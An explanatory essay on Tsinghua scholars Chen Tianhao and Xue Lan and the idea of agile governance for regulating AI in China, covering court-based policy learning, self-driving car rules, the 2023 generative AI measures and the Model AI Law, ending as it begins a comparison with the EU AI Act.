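# Chen Tianhao on agile governance and the regulation of AI

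## What is agile governance, and who is Chen Tianhao?

Chen Tianhao is a public lawyer and tenured associate professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management in Beijing. He studied law in Chongqing, Strasbourg and Bordeaux, where he received his doctorate in 2017. He is known mainly for his work on French administrative law and on administrative contracts (agreements between public bodies and private parties). Tsinghua now also lists AI legislation and the governance of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) among his research interests.

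Some of this newer work is about agile governance (敏捷治理), which means governing a fast-changing technology through early, limited measures that the regulator revises often and works out with those it governs. Chen did not coin the term, and the best-known Chinese account of it is by a senior colleague, Xue Lan. Xue held leading posts at Chen's school from 2000 to 2018, including dean, and now heads Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua.

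### The problem of timing

Technology usually changes faster than the law can respond, which scholars call the pacing problem. Cars are the standard example. In *Agile Governance*, the podcast host Kuo points out that cars were on the roads before anyone had invented speed limits, driving licences or traffic lights. Xue (2026), speaking in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, gives a chronology. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, the car was a toy for the wealthy. Between about 1910 and 1945, Ford cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $300, the United States began building highways, and licences, traffic lights and traffic law followed. After the Second World War, mass ownership moved American families to the suburbs and made oil a matter of world politics.

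The same history illustrates a second difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to steer by the time they are known. A city government in 1900 could easily have restricted cars, but it could not have foreseen the suburbs. By 1960 the suburbs were visible, but millions of people lived in them, so cars were hard to restrict. Chinese philosophers of technology were applying the dilemma to AI by 2019, for example in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2019). The Chens here are Chen Fan and Chen Jia of Northeastern University, not Chen Tianhao.

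A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would be legislating sooner, when less is known about a technology's effects. Agile governance is meant to address both problems. The regulator acts early, while it can still influence how the technology develops, and keeps each measure small and easy to change because it expects to get something wrong.

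Xue thinks societies can't deal with AI by waiting, as they did with earlier technologies. In a July 2026 interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated, he says that societies once had several decades, even a century, to absorb a new technology, and that law-making tends to fall behind because it has to remain rigorous and deliberate. He told Kuo that new frontier models now arrive within months or even weeks of one another, and that AI affects every field, unlike biotechnology, which affects only some.

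### From the World Economic Forum to Tsinghua

The word "agile" comes from software development, where teams release a working version early and revise it in short cycles instead of specifying everything in advance. The World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the Davos meetings, did the most to bring it into policy. In January 2018 it announced a global initiative on agile governance (World Economic Forum, 2018). A month later, in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?*, Broekaert and Espinel (2018) described agile governance as policy that aims at goals rather than box-ticking, changes course when it misses them, and takes advice from a wider range of people.

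The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* followed on 24 April 2018. (In *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Hua Jie, a law scholar at Tongji University, dates it to January, perhaps because the initiative began then.) *Agile Governance* defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that governments no longer make policy alone. This definition is loose because it lists virtues and participants without specifying when a regulator should issue a rule, how to treat a firm that breaks it, or what should prompt a revision.

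Agile governance has always had supporters outside China. A group of countries signed an Agile Nations Charter in 2020, and *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty* (Callanan and Dušek, 2021) cites Japan's handling of self-driving vehicles as a success. In 2025 the World Economic Forum and the government of the United Arab Emirates launched a platform for regulatory innovation based on similar ideas (World Economic Forum, 2025).

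China took up the term within about a year of the white paper. On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) published eight principles for responsible AI, the last of which is headed 敏捷治理 (agile governance). Xue chaired the committee, according to *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019). Under the eighth principle, those who develop and govern AI should respect the way the technology develops, find and resolve risks promptly, apply the principles over a product's whole life cycle, and keep studying the dangers of more advanced systems. DigiChina's English translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), omits the word "promptly" (及时), which conveys much of the sense of agility. Neither version of the principle mentions penalties or how regulators should deal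 with firms.

In August 2019, Xue and his Tsinghua colleague Zhao Jing published "Toward agile governance" in the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. The article covered how emerging industries develop and how the state regulates them, a narrower and more practical subject than the Forum's. In *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) wrote that everyone now agreed on agility, but that a systematic account of how to achieve it was still missing. Regulators in a bureaucratic hierarchy, they added, are naturally bad at coping with uncertainty. They proposed classifying AI applications by the features of each industry and matching each class with its own set of policy tools.

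By then the phrase was in official use. Hua finds it in the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in a national standards committee's AI safety framework of September 2024. The phrase has another use in China that has little to do with regulating technology. In *超大城市敏捷治理的路径及其优化研究*, Gu and Song (2023) apply it to Shanghai's digital system for running the city, where agility means answering residents' complaints quickly.

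### Xue Lan's account

Xue gave his fullest recent explanation in Dalian, in an interview with Kuo that the Sinica Podcast released on 25 June as the video *Agile Governance* (2026). He had described the same three elements more briefly on 30 April, at a meeting on AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) includes the transcript.

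Xue begins with the regulator's attitude. Officials normally study a problem thoroughly, review all the evidence, draft a comprehensive rule, and send it through experts, stakeholders and due process. With AI, he says, the technology has changed by the time they finish. So they have to stop trying to be complete and accurate, issue a rule that may still have "some holes here and there", and update it later.

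The second element is the regulator's relation to firms. Xue wants regulators and firms to work on the risks together, instead of one chasing and the other evading. The third is the choice of tools. A regulator should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

These elements depend on one another. A regulator that knowingly issues an incomplete rule needs to be told where the gaps are, and firms usually find them first. Firms have little reason to report a gap if the regulator responds with a large fine. The exception for public danger matters just as much, since without it the arrangement would amount to a promise of leniency. Xue does not say in either interview who decides when a danger is clear enough, or by what test.

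In Washington, Chen also distinguished agile governance from what he called adaptive governance, which the Forum's definition does not do. He used "adaptive" to describe the order in which China built up its rules, learning by doing. China began with general principles, then passed basic laws on data and cybersecurity, and then issued specific regulations as new kinds of AI appeared. Agile governance, in his sense, is how a regulator behaves at any one of those stages.

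He has since extended the idea to AI agents. A 2026 newsletter of the China Development Research Foundation (CDRF) reports his remarks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with add-ons called skills. Researchers who examined 3,984 of these skills found security issues in 36.8% of them. Xue concluded that regulators must shift their attention from the content a system produces to how it behaves, and from fixed controls to boundaries that change. The case is a fair example of the pacing problem, because a rule about harmful text does little to control the actions a program takes.

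### Neighbouring ideas

Kuo asked Xue whether "agile" was just a Silicon Valley word for deregulation. Xue answered that he wants to keep the function of governance and change only how regulators perform it. Deregulation means removing rules or declining to make them, whereas his first element calls for making rules sooner than the ordinary process would. An expert whom China Daily interviewed in March 2026 made the same point by contrasting road signs and guardrails with brakes. In practice, though, if a regulator issues a light first rule and never revises it, firms will experience it as deregulation.

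Inclusive and prudential regulation (包容审慎监管) is the concept closest to agile governance, and Chinese writers often use the two together. It is the official principle of giving new industries time and room for error while intervening in proportion to public risk. It concerns how much officials should tolerate, whereas agile governance concerns how fast they should learn and revise their approach. A case from Nanjing shows that regulation can be inclusive without being agile. *Ecosystem Transition and System Innovation of Inclusive Regulation for Emerging Industries* examines the city's market in long-term rental flats, where companies such as Danke Apartment grew with official support. The tolerant approach helped the industry grow, but companies collapsed after a major external shock. The study attributes this to regulators who had been slow to update their methods and had coordinated poorly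 with one another.

The American and European scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed a more exact theory, experimentalist governance. Xu (2026), in *Experimentalist Governance*, summarises it as a cycle of four steps: a central body sets broad goals and ways to measure them; local units pursue the goals as they see fit; their results are evaluated and compared; and everyone adjusts and starts again. Agile governance lacks the comparison. A single regulator can be agile by revising a rule whenever it learns of a fault, whereas experimentalist governance requires several attempts side by side, so that revisions are based on evidence about which one worked. Chinese usage does not clearly separate the two concepts, and Xu makes inclusiveness and prudence part of his own definition of experimentalist governance.

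All of these approaches can use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test a product under relaxed or special rules for a limited time. In Xu's description, an AI provider and a government department agree on a plan before the product goes on the market. Officials then follow the trial through direct monitoring, test reports and feedback from the people it affects. The firm adjusts its model or service after a minor warning, and the trial ends after a serious one. If the same fault recurs, the regulator has grounds to change the general rule.

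Xu proposes some limits on this relaxation. A firm would escape liability for unforeseen technical faults only if it had filed a risk assessment in advance, carried out the agreed safeguards and reported regularly to the authorities. It would remain liable for serious harm it caused on purpose or through gross negligence.

China has used such trials for some years. Beijing opened one for financial technology in December 2019, and by Xu's count ten cities and regions had admitted 93 projects just over a year later. In December 2025 the industry ministry allowed two car models to drive themselves under set conditions, at limited speeds, on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Huang and Qin (2026), in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, note that the national plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to mention sandboxes for emerging industries. The plan pairs sandboxes with trigger-based regulation.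 Huang and Qin recommend trigger-based regulation for the known risks of a mature industry and sandboxes for the unknown risks of a young one.

Soft law means norms without binding legal force, such as ethical codes, industry standards and best practices. The 2019 principles are soft law. So are most of the examples in Broekaert and Espinel, who praise a voluntary American framework for cybersecurity and the Asilomar principles on AI research. Espinel runs a trade association of software companies, which may partly explain the praise. Soft law is quick to write and change, so agile regulators will often use it, but they can also use binding rules. Xue's example of a quick response is China's interim measures on generative AI, which bind the companies that offer such services.

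### Where Chen comes in

Xue took his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon, and he asks a policy scholar's question about how the state can act in time. Chen belongs to the same Tsinghua circle. The institute that Xue heads carries Chen's profile, and Zhao Jing, Xue's co-author, has also written with Chen. Chen's training in administrative law leads him to ask what binds the regulator. Administrative lawyers ask which statute gives an agency its power, what procedure it must follow, what reasons it owes to the people it affects, and which court can overrule it. All of these questions arise when an agency issues rules with admitted gaps, cooperates closely with the firms it oversees, and decides case by case when to punish.

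A version of the problem arises in Chen's older field. French law lets a public body change a contract on its own authority when the public interest requires it, but the body must compensate the other party, who can enforce that duty. Chen has written on how Chinese public bodies may change and end such agreements and on how courts should review their legality. With several colleagues, he has also studied how officials behave when judges can check their work. His 2023 article with Xu Wei, "Regulating Agile Supervision", covers agile supervision (敏捷监管), the narrower practice in which a regulator adjusts its rules and enforcement quickly as it learns.

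## What has Chen argued about agile regulation?

Chen has done all his scholarly work on new technology with co-authors. Tsinghua University lists five such works under digital law. Three are articles, on agile supervision, local courts and self-driving cars, and two are versions of a model AI law that he drafted with a large group of scholars. The article on courts bears most directly on a weak point in Xue's account, which is that the regulator depends on firms to reveal the gaps in its rules. Chen and his co-authors describe a source of information that doesn't depend on firms.

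### Open finance data

In 2023, Chen and Xu Wei, a doctoral candidate at his school, published "Regulating Agile Supervision: Regulatory Challenges and Improvement Paths for Open Finance Data" in the journal *Governance Studies*. The Chinese title begins 规范敏捷监管, and 规范 as a verb means to bring something under rules. Chen and Xu thus treat agile supervision as something that needs regulation itself, whereas Xue presents it mainly as a better way to regulate. A year earlier, Liu Quan (2022) had warned in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* that flexible regulation easily becomes unpredictable. The title does not show which failings Chen and Xu found or which legal limits they favour, but other work on open finance explains why the field is hard for an agile regulator.

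A bank sees its customers' income and spending day by day, so it has a good idea of who can repay a loan, while a new lender has no such records. A Tsinghua summary of *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2025) describes open banking as an attempt to break the banks' monopoly on these records. Customers gain the right to let other banks or financial technology firms use their transaction data. Open finance extends this right to financial products other than bank accounts.

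Chinese banks began moving into open banking before China had legal rules for it. Xu Ke (2019), in *开放银行的制度构造与监管回应*, recounts that nine British institutions began sharing data on 13 January 2018, and that an EU directive in force from that year required banks to open their payment interfaces to outside firms. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank launched its own version that July, and two larger Chinese banks followed with announcements in August and September. Xu Ke, a law scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, proposed rules for the software interfaces, the shared data and the platforms. He wanted regulators to treat all participants equally, nudge them instead of compelling them, and rely on technical tools where possible. His preference for nudging resembles Xue's, but he thought open banking had depended on state action everywhere and was never just the result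 of innovation by firms.

Mistakes in this field are hard to undo because a regulator cannot easily retrieve records that a bank has already passed to a dozen apps. Revising a rule later protects future customers but does little for those whose data has spread.

Cooperation with firms also leaves out the customer, whose interests may differ from those of both the bank and the new entrant. Yuan Kang and Wei Yang (2025), in *金融控股集团数据共享的制度障碍及其优化*, studied data sharing between companies in the same financial group, a narrower subject than open finance. They found that several regulators had issued fragmented rules, that customers' consent had become a formality, and that the parties' interests conflicted. They suggest dedicated rules that presume a customer's authorisation unless the customer opts out. This would speed up sharing, but customers who never notice the option would lose what little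 say they have. Fragmented rules are also a problem for agile supervision, because a regulator that quickly revises its own rule changes only one part of the system.

CGAP, a financial inclusion organisation, advises financial authorities to plan their supervision while they are still designing the rules for open finance. Otherwise, it warns, they risk gaps in their data, duplicated work and staff whose training does not reflect the policy's aims. This qualifies the advice to issue an imperfect rule and repair it later, because a regulator can repair a rule only if it has arranged in advance to find out what is going wrong.

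### Local courts as a source of information

In Chen's next article, *The Court as a Policy Information Discoverer* (Chen, Xu and Zhao, 2024), he, Xu Wei and Zhao Jing ask what local courts contribute to policy in new industries. They write that most earlier research concerned constitutional and supreme courts, which influence policy from the top by interpreting the law. They study how local courts influence it from the bottom up. When digital technology changes an industry quickly, governments often lack the information they need, while local judges see the resulting disputes every day.

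Courts wait for people to sue, so judges do not go looking for this information. Chen and colleagues describe three ways judges still uncover it, which they call collecting, scanning and extracting. Suppose, for example, that an app sends cleaners to people's homes, a cleaner floods a flat, and the owner sues the app.

- **Collecting.** The court hears from people who would otherwise struggle to take part in policymaking. No ministry would have thought to consult this flat owner, whereas the company may well have lobbyists.
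- **Scanning.** A court that hears many disputes can see which problems recur, and an extreme case can show where an existing policy stops working. If the app chooses the cleaner and sets the price, for example, a rule written for online noticeboards may no longer fit.
- **Extracting.** Each side proposes a different answer and attacks the other's evidence. The judge might decide that the app is liable only if it failed to check the cleaner's record. Policymakers then have a possible rule that somebody has already applied to real facts.

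A judgment in one case does not oblige a ministry to change its policy, so the court still has to pass on what it has learned. Chen and co-authors write that local courts tell policymakers about the recurring problems they see, and policymakers may then act on them.

The study uses six real cases from emerging industries about platform liability, privacy and data ownership. Chen and colleagues identify three kinds of information problem in them: biased sources, unclear boundaries and a lack of workable alternatives. Each of the three steps seems to address one of these problems. Collecting brings in other voices, scanning helps locate a boundary, and extracting produces an alternative.

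Besides the court decisions, the authors drew on 28 interviews, conducted between July 2020 and January 2021 with 14 judges, 11 government officials and three legislators. The judges, who made up half of the interviewees, know what their courts pass on but may know less about what becomes of it. The authors present the six cases as illustrations, so they can show that the process is possible but not how often it happens. Measuring that would require following a broad sample of judgments, including those that policymakers ignored.

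This argument differs from an older one about judges as lawmakers. In *Innovation Through Interpretation*, Li examines how China's lower courts and the Supreme People's Court together respond to social needs by interpreting the law in ways that create new doctrine. Chen and his co-authors argue that a local judge can influence policy without creating any doctrine, because officials may learn something from the case. The top-down route also remains in use. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a policy document on AI, and Supreme People's Court Monitor thinks the court probably coordinated the drafting with other state bodies.

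Courts are useful to an agile regulator mainly because they hear from people whom firms have harmed. A firm may report a fault that is easy to fix and keep quiet about one that is central to its business. A claimant has the opposite incentive, and the court makes both sides support what they say. But courts hear only the problems that people sue over. Someone who never learns that an app has sold their data will not sue, nor will someone whose loss is too small to justify the trouble. The information also tends to arrive after the harm. Litigation can therefore help a regulator correct a rule, but it helps little with the early half of the Collingridge dilemma, before anyone has been hurt.

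Access to court judgments affects who can use the information in them. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* gives several reasons for publishing them, including that they help leaders make decisions. A local court that publishes less can still report to officials privately, but regulators in other provinces and researchers looking for patterns across many courts would find it harder to learn from its cases.

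### Self-driving cars

In 2025 Chen and Liu Yuchen published "How to Govern Autonomous Driving?" in the *Zhejiang Academic Journal*. They named three subjects in the subtitle: how the driving functions are achieved, what ethical challenges arise, and what system of governance should apply. These headings also fit China's existing regime for self-driving cars, a useful example of adaptive regulation for a single AI technology. That regime is the government's work, not Chen and Liu's proposal.

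The legal questions depend on how much the car can do. At Level 3 of the usual scale, the car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no human driver within the area or conditions it was designed for. Wan Fang (2025), in *Regulatory Challenges and Legal Responses to Autonomous Driving in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that traffic law assumes a human driver, whom the technology replaces. Lawmakers must therefore decide which cars to allow on the road, who is responsible for a traffic offence, and how to protect safety and privacy. Each decision is harder because human drivers will share the road with automated cars for a long time.

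Cai Lin (2025), in *Jurisprudence from "Control" to "Uncertainty Oriented"*, published in the same journal earlier that year, argues that the trolley problem does not help people understand the real problems of self-driving cars. Popular discussion of the ethics often focuses on this thought experiment, in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable crash. In a self-driving car, a system makes the decisions, so no person in the car faces that moral choice. Cai thinks the law should focus instead on whether it distributes risk fairly. For instance, a pedestrian on a test route bears some of the risk of a trial without having agreed to take part.

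China's science ministry issued an ethical guideline on driving automation on 23 July 2025. Wang and Liu (2025) write in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* that the guideline puts the safety of life first and sets different norms for different types of system. A uniform rule would work poorly, because the person in a Level 3 car must still be ready to take over the driving, while the passenger in a Level 4 car may not have to.

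Binding permission came later and was narrow, as when the industry ministry gave limited approval to two car models in December 2025. In March 2026 the ministry's former vice-minister Wang Jiangping said that rules for the technology were new everywhere and that China should try them out first, paying particular attention to data. Huanqiu, which reported his remarks, also describes a carmaker that worked with local traffic police in 2025 to train Level 3 users through simulations, lessons in real cars and online courses. Others in the industry wanted separate codes of conduct for human and machine drivers.

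The handover from car to driver at Level 3 shows how a regulator could learn under such a regime. Deciding fairly who is responsible for a crash just after the car signals the driver to take over requires knowing how long drivers take to regain control. A regulator could begin with a low speed limit, require firms to report every handover, and raise the limit only if drivers respond in time. If they do not, it could lower the limit, demand better warnings, or make the manufacturer liable for a longer period after the signal. Each change is small, and the regulator can say beforehand what evidence would lead to it.

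*Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises trials of this kind, contending that the technology has forced society to serve as its laboratory. It traces the risks to slow regulation, misleading marketing and conflicts over permission to use the road. It also argues that sandboxes cannot cope with the difficulties of real traffic and that adaptive governance pays too little attention to ethics. The article recommends moving governance from test sites to real social settings, measuring public acceptance alongside technical performance, and giving affected groups a part in decisions.

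The criticism of sandboxes is persuasive where the designated roads are easy, because a car's good performance on a quiet expressway is little evidence of how it will handle a crowded junction. But studying the car at the junction exposes more people to risk who never volunteered, so consent matters more under the proposal than it did in the sandbox. The article also argues that regulators should learn from social friction. Lawsuits are one form of such friction, so this argument is close to what Chen, Xu and Zhao say about courts.

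### Ethics review and AI agents

Ethics review works at an earlier stage than courts or road trials, since a committee examines a research project before it begins. In June 2023 Chen discussed with *Caixin Weekly* how to improve China's ethics reviews, using responsible innovation, the idea that researchers should consider the social effects of their work while they can still change it. In November he explained to *Legal Daily* the new Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology, which ten government departments had jointly issued on a trial basis.

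Review before a project starts and revision afterwards can complement each other. A committee can stop an experiment that would do irreversible harm, whereas a regulator that learns from mistakes would discover the harm too late. But the committee has to decide when there is the least evidence, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. If it approved a project once and never reviewed it again, it would do little for agility, however early it acted.

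AI agents are among Chen's research interests, but none of the five digital-law works on Tsinghua's list has them as its declared subject. Xue, not Chen, made the remarks on OpenClaw and drew the distinction between agile and adaptive governance.

### Do these pieces form one theory?

Chen's articles share a concern more than a theory. A regulator that acts early must act on poor information, and Chen's work touches on how it can learn more and what should restrain it in the meantime. The court study answers the first question in some detail, and he and Xu Wei take up the second in "Regulating Agile Supervision". But the court study offers an explanation of how institutions work, while a theory of agile regulation would also have to set standards for when an agency may issue an incomplete rule, how soon it must review that rule, and what someone harmed in the meantime can claim.

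The pieces have different sets of authors, which is another reason not to read them as parts of one system. Xu Wei co-wrote two of the articles, Zhao Jing co-wrote one, and Liu Yuchen worked only on the article about driving. The model AI law had many drafters, so its provisions are poor evidence of Chen's own views.

Combining these ideas would create a conflict between leniency and learning. *Experimentalist Governance* proposes relieving firms of liability for unforeseen faults, which may encourage them to experiment and to report what goes wrong. But it also gives injured people less reason to sue, so local courts would hear less about those faults. A regulator could keep this information available by letting victims claim from a compensation fund and publishing the claims, or by making firms report every injury whether or not they were liable.

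## How does the account fit China's AI rules, and how do the EU's compare?

China regulates AI mainly through narrow rules, each written for one technology or use. This approach, known as small-incision legislation, matches what Xue means by adaptive governance because each rule builds on earlier ones. Whether the regulators have also been agile depends on how they wrote and revised each rule. The 2023 generative AI measures are a good test because both the first draft and the final text are public.

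### The sequence of rules

The series began with rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide what a platform shows to whom, which took effect in March 2022. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, traces these rules to worries about information bubbles, unfair competition and the manipulation of public opinion. The rules also deal with working conditions. Companies that dispatch delivery drivers by algorithm must not overload the drivers, as O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) point out in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*.

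The same rules created a registry, which later rules reuse. Providers must file details of their algorithms there, such as the sources of their training data and possible security risks. By August 2024 it held some 2,579 entries, according to *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. The registry gives officials information that firms might not volunteer, but officials still rely on the firms to provide it.

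Rules on deep synthesis followed in January 2023. They covered realistic images, audio and video made or altered by AI, and required providers to label this material and obtain consent from people whose faces or voices they manipulated. The generative AI measures took effect that August. Since September 2025, separate labelling measures have required both a label that people can notice and a hidden one that helps to trace the material, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

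In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline on ethics review, which sends high-risk projects to experts convened by government departments. Interim measures from the same year cover AI that imitates human company, including chatbots that Roeingh (2026) describes in *Love, Simulated* as built for personalised, emotionally intense interaction. Providers must disclose that the companion is an AI and give extra protection to vulnerable users such as children and the elderly.

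Zhang Linghan praises the whole series for responding to observable risks instead of hypothetical ones. Waiting until risks can be observed makes the rules easier to target, but under the Collingridge dilemma, it also makes the technology harder to control.

### From draft to law in four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It took comments for a month and issued the final text with six other departments in July. The measures took effect on 15 August. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change between the two texts as a sudden turn from control towards innovation, and the clauses support that description.

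| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Text in force from August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products that serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public only; firms and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
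| Output | Must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | The provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | The provider must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month limit |
| Security assessment and filing | All providers | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
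| Overuse | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

The revision left political control largely intact. Both texts require content to respect "socialist core values", and both hold the provider legally responsible as the producer of what its model generates.

Regulators seem to have made some of the changes because they learned what was feasible. No company can guarantee that every sentence in a training set of billions of documents is true, and no known method stops a language model from ever making a false statement. Any competent engineer could have told a regulator this. The regulator then kept the aim but asked for effort instead of perfection. In February 2024 a national standards committee made the clause on data more exact, for example by telling developers to reject any source in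 which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. Xue recommends this sequence.

Other changes are harder to explain that way. Removing adults from the clause on overuse solved no technical problem, but it saved providers some trouble and took a protection away from users. Three years later regulators returned to the subject in the measures on AI companions, which respond to the risk that users become emotionally dependent. Dropping the fine is less clearly a concession, because 100,000 yuan was worth only about $14,000 and a large company is unlikely to have lobbied hard to avoid it.

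Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and that such rules serve to inform and coordinate the industry. She reads the softer text as a signal of official support. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, identifies six main stakeholder groups in Chinese AI policy and finds that their interests conflicted over generative AI but converged on building up the country's AI capabilities.

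Conflict inside the government may have mattered as much as pressure from companies. The internet regulator published the April draft alone, but it issued the final text jointly with the planning commission and the ministries for science and for industry, which also have to consider economic growth. The revision probably involved learning, lobbying and bargaining, but we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing the two texts. Companies and officials could both have good reason to object to the same unworkable clause, so the content of a change is weak evidence of its cause. Stronger evidence would be a public record of who asked for each change and why the regulator agreed.

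The case is also limited evidence of agility, because most of the rewriting took place before the measures took effect. The process was an ordinary consultation, carried out unusually fast. It is weaker evidence that the regulator would correct a rule already in force that had hurt someone.

### The Model AI Law

A group of Chinese scholars has been drafting a general law to sit above these rules. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published the first version of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL), which has no legal force, in August 2023. Chen was one of many contributors to the two later versions. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0, of 16 April 2024, involved experts from 20 academic institutions and one company. The record for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL)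 v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 drafters. Chen is third only because the names after Zhou's are in roughly alphabetical order.

The main tool in every version is a negative list. A company would need a government permit to develop or provide any kind of AI on the list, and only a simpler registration for anything else. A national AI authority would coordinate supervision so that companies did not face several regulators acting separately. The draft also sets out separate duties for developers, providers and users.

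Wang and colleagues explain that version 2.0 added a committee of ethics experts, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. At least four of these five authors also helped to draft version 3.0, so they know the text well but are not neutral. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) highlights new provisions on open-source AI and intellectual property. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) stresses the clear line between licensing and registration, which was meant to spare most firms a heavy burden.

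The drafters released version 3.0 in Chinese on 29 March 2025 and a multilingual edition on 28 June. It extends a committee's ethics review from a single judgement to the whole life of a system. It also protects whistleblowers and strengthens the safe harbour, which shields providers of generative AI from liability for infringements if they meet certain conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* adds that the draft would clarify when developers of open-source models may train on copyrighted work.

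Only some of these provisions are adaptive. Tax benefits and a safe harbour make the law less burdensome but no easier to correct. The negative list could be adaptive if the authority could add and remove items as evidence came in. But Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI observed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) that version 1.0 did not explain how officials would draw up the list. Whistleblower protection helps a regulator learn, because employees may reveal faults that their company would rather hide.

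The most clearly adaptive provision, new in version 3.0, calls for officials to assess whether new and existing legal rules still suit the technology and its risks. Xue's account relies on regulators to revise their rules, whereas the provision would make checking them a legal duty. Its effect would depend on whether an agency had to act when officials found a rule out of date.

The drafters also work in an agile way, numbering their versions as software developers do. But a draft is much easier to revise than a law, because nobody has yet signed contracts or built products that depend on it.

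### Would a general law end the agile approach?

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for both 2023 and 2024. In May 2026 it said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026), which is still some way from an enacted law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a July interview with the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, recommends narrow rules first and a general law once conditions are ripe.

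Courts have had to decide cases in the meantime. A financial technology firm in Hangzhou told a worker that AI could replace him, and dismissed him after he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court held that replacing him to save money was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that the law requires for such a dismissal. It offered the judgment as an example for later cases. Chen and his co-authors think local courts can bring this kind of information to policymakers.

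In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions in 24 articles on how courts should handle AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua explained several of them in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Anyone who makes a digital double of a person needs that person's permission, and a judge can order a halt before a full trial if harm is under way or imminent. Liability is based on fault. After an accident involving a car with driver-assistance features, the driver, manufacturer and seller share liability. The opinions make the outcome of lawsuits easier to predict without a new law. However, the points Shen describes concern harm between private parties and do not address what limits an agency faces when it issues or changes a rule.

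A general law could set those limits and also grant powers. China's AI-specific rules are mostly departmental rules, which rank below both laws passed by the national legislature and regulations of the State Council. A department cannot impose new duties on people without a basis in one of these higher sources, and it cannot create a licence by its own rule. The negative list in the model law therefore needs a higher legal basis. The legislature took a small step in October 2025 when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) notes that the amendment introduced the first explicit mention of AI in that law, which now provides for state support for research and better ethical norms.

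Whether a general law would slow regulators down depends on how much detail the legislature puts into it. If the law set out the agencies' powers, the procedure for changing a rule, the dates for review and the remedies for people harmed, regulators could keep revising technical requirements in lower-level rules. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), by Xu and Zhang of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, recommends a similar division between a general part and specific rules. If the law instead defined each kind of model and prescribed tests for it, regulators would need the legislature to amend it whenever the technology changed.

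China's privacy law shows how a detailed draft can become outdated. According to DigiChina, scholars finished a draft in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the project then stalled. When legislators returned to it more than a decade later, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft survived in the 2021 law. Waiting can also help, since O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan point out that earlier, narrow internet rules became building blocks for the Cybersecurity Law.

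### The EU AI Act

Chen trained in France, but he does not appear to have published a comparison of Chinese and European AI law, so this one relies on the laws themselves and on other scholars. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, call the EU's model paternalistic prevention and describe China and Britain as having a model in which the regulator acts as a companion to industry. These labels reflect a difference in attitude, but they are too favorable to China and obscure how much of the EU AI Act is open to change.

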